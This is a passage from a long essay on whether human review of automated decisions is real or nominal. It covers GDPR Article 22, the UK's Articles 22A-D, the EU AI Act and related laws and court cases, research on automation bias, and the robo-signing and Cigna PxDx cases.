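Regulators can also bring cases and impose large fines. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (quoted in Xinhua's *Uber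 fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerns events between 2018 and 2022, so the fine came more than three and a half years after those events. That delay may make the fine less of a deterrent than its size suggests for a company that gives less weight to future losses, or for a manager who expects to have changed jobs by then.

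### Britain's three definitions

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

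The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets those words strictly in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO says the reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, take the relevant data into account, and have the power to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's limits. The reviewer should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked cases with no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement.

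The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to a hiring manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. She was trained to review everyone, but she studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the decisions about the red candidates are solely automated, even though she clicked on each rejection. Successful and rejected candidates in the same hiring round can therefore fall under different legal rules.

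This is probably the closest any official text comes to distinguishing genuine from nominal involvement, and it puts the line in the right place. But the same Act sets a much weaker standard for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The doctor who never opens the file had that opportunity every time he clicked, so his decisions would not count as entirely automated by this standard.

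Under a third arrangement, the police can skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that they reconsider the automated decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Someone could therefore be subject to an automated decision and receive human judgment later, without being able to ask for it.

Ministers can also change what the general test means. Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to make regulations declaring that certain kinds of decision do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. Parliament must approve the regulations, but the Article does not require the people involved in making those decisions to think about the cases. A future government could use this power to stop firms from counting a click of approval as human review, or to declare that a click is enough for, say, small loans.

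### Why a nominal human is worth having

Rules that apply only to "solely" automated decisions give companies a reason to add a person. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, explains that data protection law may require human review, and that human review also determines whether a decision is solely automated. A company that can point to a reviewer may therefore fall outside Article 22.

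A nominal reviewer leaves the person affected by a decision worse off than open automation would. If a lender admits that software refused her loan, she can ask about the logic involved, demand human review and contest the refusal. If the lender says that an employee made the decision, she loses the special rights that Article 22 would have given her, because in theory a human has already judged her case, even though the employee exercised no real judgment.

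A lender's incentive to fake human review depends on whether the law allows automated decisions. Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year, with the same invented costs as before: $20 for a real six-minute review and 20 cents for a click. If the law bans full automation, real reviews cost $2 million and clicking costs $20,000, so faking saves $1.98 million. If the law instead allows automation but gives every applicant the right to a human review, and 2% ask for one, real reviews cost $40,000. Clicking through all 100,000 applications would then save only $20,000.

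A looser law can therefore remove most of the reward for faking human review. But people would then review 2,000 applications instead of 100,000, at least among lenders that had obeyed the stricter law. Whether this is a loss depends on how many lenders were really reviewing applications under the stricter law.

Having a person rubber-stamp automated decisions doesn't exempt a company from the law, and a company that relies on it is taking a risk. The CJEU looked past the formal division of labour between SCHUFA and the banks, the Amsterdam court looked past Uber's protocols, and Article 22A now makes the substance of human involvement part of the definition of a solely automated decision. That doesn't mean the risk is large. The ICO found that most employers it dealt with believed their hiring software only supported human decisions, when the evidence suggested that it was making some of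 them.

The EDPS suggests a better starting point, which is that organisations should presume a process is automated where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and build their oversight accordingly. The EDPS does not present this as an interpretation of the law. If it were a legal rule, though, companies would lose the advantage of hiring someone just to click "approve", because to avoid Article 22 they would have to show that their reviewers made a difference to the decisions.

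Some decisions are too quick and numerous for anyone to show that a person properly considered each one. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* records a collective claim in the Netherlands, in which a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software assign trips to drivers and set the pay for each one. Adding reviewers would hardly be practical, because nobody could think properly about every fare while the passenger waits. If the foundation wins, Uber would therefore have to find an exception that applies or change how it sets pay and allocates trips.

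### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

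Adding a clerk doesn't remove these duties, so the Act avoids the main weakness of Article 22. But it mostly requires that someone be able to intervene, not that a person decide each case. An employer could appoint a well-trained supervisor who can override the software but monitors only the totals while it rejects thousands of applicants.

One exception covers high-risk systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

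The Act also has a smaller loophole, which lets a system in a high-risk field avoid being classed as high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment or improves work that a person has already completed. This gives developers some reason to describe a product as preparation, much as SCHUFA described its scores. The Act limits this by always classing systems in those fields as high-risk if they profile people.

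None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Developers and users were due to comply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

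### Acts that only a person can perform

Some laws allow only a person to make certain decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI, but the software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must review and consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

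This wording is much stronger than a ban on solely automated decisions, which an insurer could escape by having a doctor sign refusals without opening the files. Because it describes the work the doctor must do, a doctor who refuses a back operation that way has broken the rule. It also burdens insurers less than it seems to, because the restriction on software covers only refusals, delays and changes. An insurer can let AI approve claims and have its doctors review only the cases where a patient's care might be refused, delayed or changed.

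Requiring a human decision doesn't make careless reviews easy to detect. A patient would need the insurer's records to show that its doctor spent four seconds on her case, and a doctor who took longer could still have been careless.

American copyright law reserves authorship for people, and it encourages human authorship by granting copyright rather than by imposing penalties. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with his AI system named as its author, and the Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the author of a registered work must in the first instance be a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, leaving the ruling in place.

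The rule gives publishers and film studios a reason to keep people involved, since anyone can copy a work that nobody owns. But the courts have not settled how much a person has to contribute. The appeals court said that people can use AI to make a work, and it did not consider whether Thaler himself was the author, because he had raised that argument too late. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control to be the author of the output.

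Thaler lost partly because he told the office that a machine had made the picture. An applicant who hid this and named himself as the author might well have obtained a registration, since the office depends largely on what applicants disclose. A court could cancel it later, but only if somebody challenged the claim and found evidence of how he made the picture.

Evidence that an arbitrator delegated a decision to AI can be thin, as in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a petition filed in a federal court in California in April 2025. John LaPaglia had lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the Steam video game store, and asked the court to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had handed part of the decision to ChatGPT. According to the petition, the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article and had wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos.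 The award also allegedly relied on facts that nobody had presented to him.

The petition's legal argument is attractive: people who agree to arbitration give up their right to go to court in exchange for a decision by a particular person, and a decision by someone or something else is not what they agreed to. The evidence that the arbitrator used AI is much weaker. Human arbitrators also get facts wrong and have holidays coming up. LaPaglia's side asked ChatGPT whether a passage looked machine-written, but its answer of yes proves very little. A record of the arbitrator's own reasoning, or his answers to questions about the case, would be far better evidence than either side's arguments about prose style.

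### Loosening the rules

Kulveit and colleagues predicted that laws protecting human decisions would be stopgaps, because they cost money and competitors elsewhere may not be bound by them. Recent changes give that prediction some support.

Britain's new Articles, which define meaningful involvement, also allow most solely automated decisions that the old Article 22 restricted. The ICO calls the result "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. People must still be able to learn about a decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter rule still applies mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new regime is not retroactive.

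In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar change to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that Article 22 would become a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could also call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

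The second change may matter more than the first. If a human alternative counts against necessity, companies have a legal reason to ask whether an employee could do the job. Otherwise, a lender could claim that it needs automation because it has chosen to automate.

This proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and must next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Business groups may not get what they want. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' federation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the member states are retreating from simplifying the GDPR. So far, pressure to loosen the rules has produced only a delay to the AI Act and an unresolved debate over Article 22.

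Utah has gone further with one narrow decision, renewing a prescription, which normally needs a licensed clinician's approval. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, under a scheme that temporarily relaxes rules for companies testing AI. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they take effect, and after that the software can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes controlled substances, so the strong painkillers in the earlier example still need a prescriber's signature.

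Supporters of looser rules have a reasonable case. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a busy doctor to click "approve" gains nothing from the doctor's involvement. The British government considered the old rules too complex and wanted faster, more consistent decisions and more innovation, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* (2026) presents simpler rules as essential to Europe's long-term competitiveness. The Commission promised that its whole digital package would save €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), though most of the package has nothing to do with human decisions.

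They can also cite doubts raised by supporters of strong oversight. The EDPS warns that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes, and that a badly designed combination can be as slow as a human and as rigid as a machine. If a required reviewer only clicks to approve, repealing the requirement saves money and makes the process more honest.

That argument is convincing for routine renewals, where the right answer is usually obvious and a doctor can still see the patient if something changes. It is weaker for a decision such as closing a driver's account, where the driver may be the only person who can supply the useful information. Another weakness is that a badly enforced rule is not necessarily useless. California's law and the ICO's draft guidance call for work that a competent person could actually do, and a regulator could find out who was doing that work by planting a few false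 recommendations.

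## Experiments on whether human reviewers still judge for themselves

Researchers already often plant false recommendations in laboratory experiments to see who notices them, and have tested radiologists, general physicians and members of the public this way. Other experiments compare how a person and an AI perform together with how each performs alone, to find out whether the person makes the result better or worse.

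### Adding a person to a better machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, which puts tests with different scoring on one scale. (For comparison, one standard deviation in the height of adult men is about seven centimetres.)

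On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at knowing when to trust the AI.

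This result is discouraging for anyone who wants human reviewers to improve accuracy, but it is also evidence that they don't fully defer to the AI. The people judging hotel reviews would have scored 73% if they had accepted every AI answer. They scored lower, so they must have changed some answers, and more often for the worse. An employer who cares only about accuracy would therefore want to remove them.

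Newer experiments found much the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35, though this figure rests on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. The team checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly convincing evidence of a general pattern. The experiments differ too much for the average to predict what will happen in a particular job.

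Doctors can gain little from an AI that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half the doctors also consult GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why it helped so little.

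### How many planted errors reviewers catch

When an AI is accurate, a reviewer who disagrees with it looks stubborn, so researchers have to make the AI give wrong answers to find out whether people can judge independently when it matters.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the supplied rating was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 20% right, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 45%.

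These catch rates are far below the 60% assumed for the insurance reviewer in the earlier example. If she caught only 20% of the system's errors, she would prevent $10 of harm per case but cause $9.50 through her own mistakes, leaving a net benefit of only 50 cents per case before her pay.

The figures probably exaggerate the problem in real clinics, though. Sánchez points out that the AI was fictitious, it erred far more often than real tools do, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated those 12 scans without any suggestion.

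A smaller study that Sánchez describes did make that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. This is more worrying than Dratsch's result, because the readers could find many of these cancers on their own but missed them when the AI didn't mark them. However, the study had only ten readers, and its cases included unusually many AI errors.

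Experience helps, but not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the AI had wrongly flagged something harmless, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. But Dratsch's very experienced radiologists still missed more than half of the planted errors.

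Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three clean cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points.

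The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it cannot rule out that the course helped somewhat. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Some of this deference may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same bad advice misled doctors to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

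### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

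Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

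The basic finding is well supported, because the researchers assigned right and wrong answers at random and all three experiments produced effects of similar size. But the 80% figure overstates how much judgment people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own, so many of those counted as following it would have made the same mistake anyway. Accuracy fell by 14 points overall, and participants opened the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points.

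The word "surrender" also overstates what the experiments measured, because they did not distinguish people who copied the chatbot's answer from people who worked through its explanation and found it convincing.

A reviewer should also be able to say she doesn't know, so that someone else can look at the case. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. When the AI's answer was displayed automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. In an experiment that also measured confidence, AI lowered people's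 accuracy from 28% to 10% but raised their confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

The experiments use questions that the AI gets wrong, so their results can't be explained by people sensibly trusting a good adviser. For the same reason, they don't show how people treat an AI that is usually right, which is more common at work.

### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers in these experiments faced far more errors than they would at work. Dratsch's fictitious AI was wrong on 12 scans out of 40, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot on about half of the puzzles. Research on visual search suggests that people do even worse when errors are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people look for tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. People who almost always answer "no"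 learn to expect that answer and stop looking sooner.

A mistaken recommendation can be harder to spot than a tool in a suitcase, because the reviewer doesn't know what the mistake will look like. But none of the experiments above varied how often the AI was wrong, so applying the luggage findings to AI is an inference.

Even an attentive reviewer has good reason to overrule a better AI less often. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how often doctors who are right in 80% of cases could recognise the mistakes of a system that is right in 90%. Suppose each case has a yes-or-no answer and the doctor and the system err independently. Only the system is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. When they disagree, the system is therefore right about 69% of the time.

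If the system improves to 99%, the two figures become 19.8% and 0.8%, and it is right in 96% of disagreements. To justify overruling it, what the doctor knows about the particular patient now has to outweigh odds of about 25 to one against her, up from about two to one. She may still have good reason to overrule it if she knows something the system doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking his tablets, but she rarely will if she sees only the same scan, however carefully she looks.

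Better AI can make human involvement nominal even if reviewers stay careful. A reviewer may study every scan, but if she is sensible, she will almost always agree with the AI.

Patients may still be better off. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, errors go uncaught in 5% of cases. If the system's error rate falls to 1% and reviewers catch only a fifth of its errors, that figure falls to 0.8%.

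### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who mostly agree also get less practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

The best-known medical evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

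A drop of six percentage points is large, but the design can't establish that AI caused it. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so a seasonal change or another trend could explain the drop. Once AI was available, doctors may also have used it for different patients from those who received a standard colonoscopy. The researchers adjusted for several differences and still found a decline, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. The study also can't show whether doctors had lost some ability or made less effort when the AI was off.

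The loss might not matter much to a hospital that always has the AI running. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, this kind of AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. But the loss matters a great deal if the hospital relies on doctors to notice what the AI misses, because they must then keep looking for themselves.

### Cutting human reading on purpose

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a breast cancer screening method that deliberately used less human judgment. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or a method in which an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. With the AI method, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

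The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. That is close to the 50% cut that would have come from dropping the second reader for everyone, which means the AI sent only a small share of women to two readers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group.

Finding more cancers with fewer readers is reassuring only if those readers don't also miss more. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Sánchez gives rates of 1.55 per thousand with AI and 1.76 without. AusDoc's headline reported this as a 12% cut, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully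 worse by the standard its designers had set. AI-supported reading also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, without more false alarms. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

MASAI is much stronger evidence than the planted-error experiments because it involved real patients, real radiologists and a real AI. It shows that screening can drop most second readings without finding fewer cancers, so finding more cancer is no longer a reason to have two radiologists read every mammogram. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that screening can do without human readers altogether.

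### What makes reviewers think

One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested this and two similar designs on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. A 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a more serious drawback. Veterinary radiologists who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

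Deciding first therefore protects reviewers' independence better than their accuracy. It also loses much of the time AI was supposed to save, because the reviewer has to do the whole job herself.

Requiring reasons works partly by making people expect to answer for their decisions. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports that Dratsch thinks a sense of accountability can reduce automation bias. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people in a flight simulator made fewer errors from automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But the study predates language models that can write reviewers' reasons for them.

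In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback, and in one of their experiments the payment raised the share of correct answers among people with AI only from 11% to 16%. The tasks were different, but feedback may explain much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiment. However, an employer can give instant feedback only if someone already knows the right answer, and then the review is unnecessary.

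Planted errors avoid this problem, because whoever plants them knows the answer. Wolfe's group tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but people missed fewer when the search was interrupted by short periods in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. This training took time and led to more false alarms, because it made people more willing to report a target without making them better at telling targets from harmless objects. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and an employer wants reviewers to see errors in 10%. For every 1,000 real cases, the employer has to add 100 with planted errors, which gives reviewers 10% more work. It must also make sure that no planted error reaches a customer or patient.

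Warnings can direct reviewers to the cases that need attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

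This result is useful for patients but less so for independent human judgment, because the doctors relied on more AI to tell them when to doubt the first model. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green and the doctors would get no warning. The hospital might also question why it needed the doctors if the other models reliably caught the first one's mistakes.

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. They made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, they came with larger gains over people working alone, but the studies that offered them may have differed in other ways. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase a doctor's trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

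Giving people and AI separate parts of a task may work better than having a person check everything the AI does. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, though they caution that this doesn't prove the division was the cause. A person doing her own part has to think about it, but she will not catch errors in the AI's part.

### When mistakes have consequences

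Nobody in the planted-error experiments could lose a licence or harm a patient. Real liability might make professionals more careful, as the flight simulator results suggest, but it could also make them more likely to defer to the AI. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if she rejects a correct one. If the AI is right in 96% of the cases where they disagree, agreeing with it will usually be safer for her career. Courts have had few chances to clarify this liability. According to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England had just received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

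Laboratory sessions are also too short to show what happens to a reviewer's attention over months. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, as the British regulator's draft guidance would require, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A reviewer who did this every day might well give up. Mitchell and colleagues call this problem "approval fatigue" when it affects people who supervise AI agents.

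Professionals at work may be less suggestible than they seem in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared assessments for doctors seeing real patients. The researchers found no detectable difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans between the notes of doctors who had this help and the notes of those who did not. They took this as evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors, so the comparison doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught its mistakes.

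## Records from workplaces where a human must review or sign

Few organisations publish how long their reviewers spend on a case or how often they change the outcome. Outsiders learn this mostly from lawsuits, leaked documents and inspections, which tend to cover organisations that somebody already suspected. These records can't show how common review in name only is, but some show in detail how it happens, and one of the best-documented cases did not involve AI.

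### Swearing to unread files

In many American states, a lender must go to court to take the home of someone who has stopped paying the mortgage. An employee of the servicer, the company that collects the payments, usually signs an affidavit swearing to personal knowledge of the debt. After the housing crash of 2008, servicers needed huge numbers of these affidavits, and the employees who signed them in bulk became known as robo-signers.

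ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* collects 2010 testimony from employees who signed foreclosure documents for lenders. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and possibly 10,000. Even if he did nothing else, he had only one to two minutes for each. Neither he nor his team checked the information. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and relied on a contractor to check the facts. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase admitted she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

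The banks replied that the foreclosures were justified despite the bad paperwork. GMAC said it began foreclosure only after many months of missed payments and failed attempts to find an alternative, according to National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010). Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said, "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house."

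Federal bank regulators partly agreed. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) covered 14 servicers that together held more than two-thirds of the market. Examiners found that signers often had not checked the documents. But in the roughly 2,800 files they read, the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans, and the servicers had the documents needed to prove their right to foreclose.

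Some foreclosures, however, should have stopped because the borrower was protected as a member of the armed forces, had just filed for bankruptcy, or was keeping up with payments under a trial agreement. An attentive signer might have noticed some of these cases. The examiners could not estimate the number of such cases nationally, because they had read few files and had chosen them partly for signs of trouble.

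Robo-signing was able to continue because most of the affidavits supported the right outcome and hardly anyone challenged them. ProPublica reported that homeowners rarely contested foreclosures. A borrower who knows she is a year behind on her mortgage has little reason to ask whether whoever signed the affidavit had read her file.

### Seconds per claim

The health insurer Cigna faced a stricter rule, since many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many claims they had cleared.

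The software behind this, called PxDx, compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and sent mismatches to a doctor to refuse. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

Before PxDx, refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna often paid small claims without looking at them. The requirement for a doctor's review therefore protected patients even when no doctor reviewed anything, because it made refusal expensive. PxDx removed that protection by making refusals nearly free. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

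Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previous record of vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor gave a reason specific to the patient, so he may have actually reviewed the case, though badly.

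Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case continue. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the software. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge held that the plan could not mean an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But he dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. The patients can therefore pursue Cigna over who made the decision without first proving that the decision was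 wrong.

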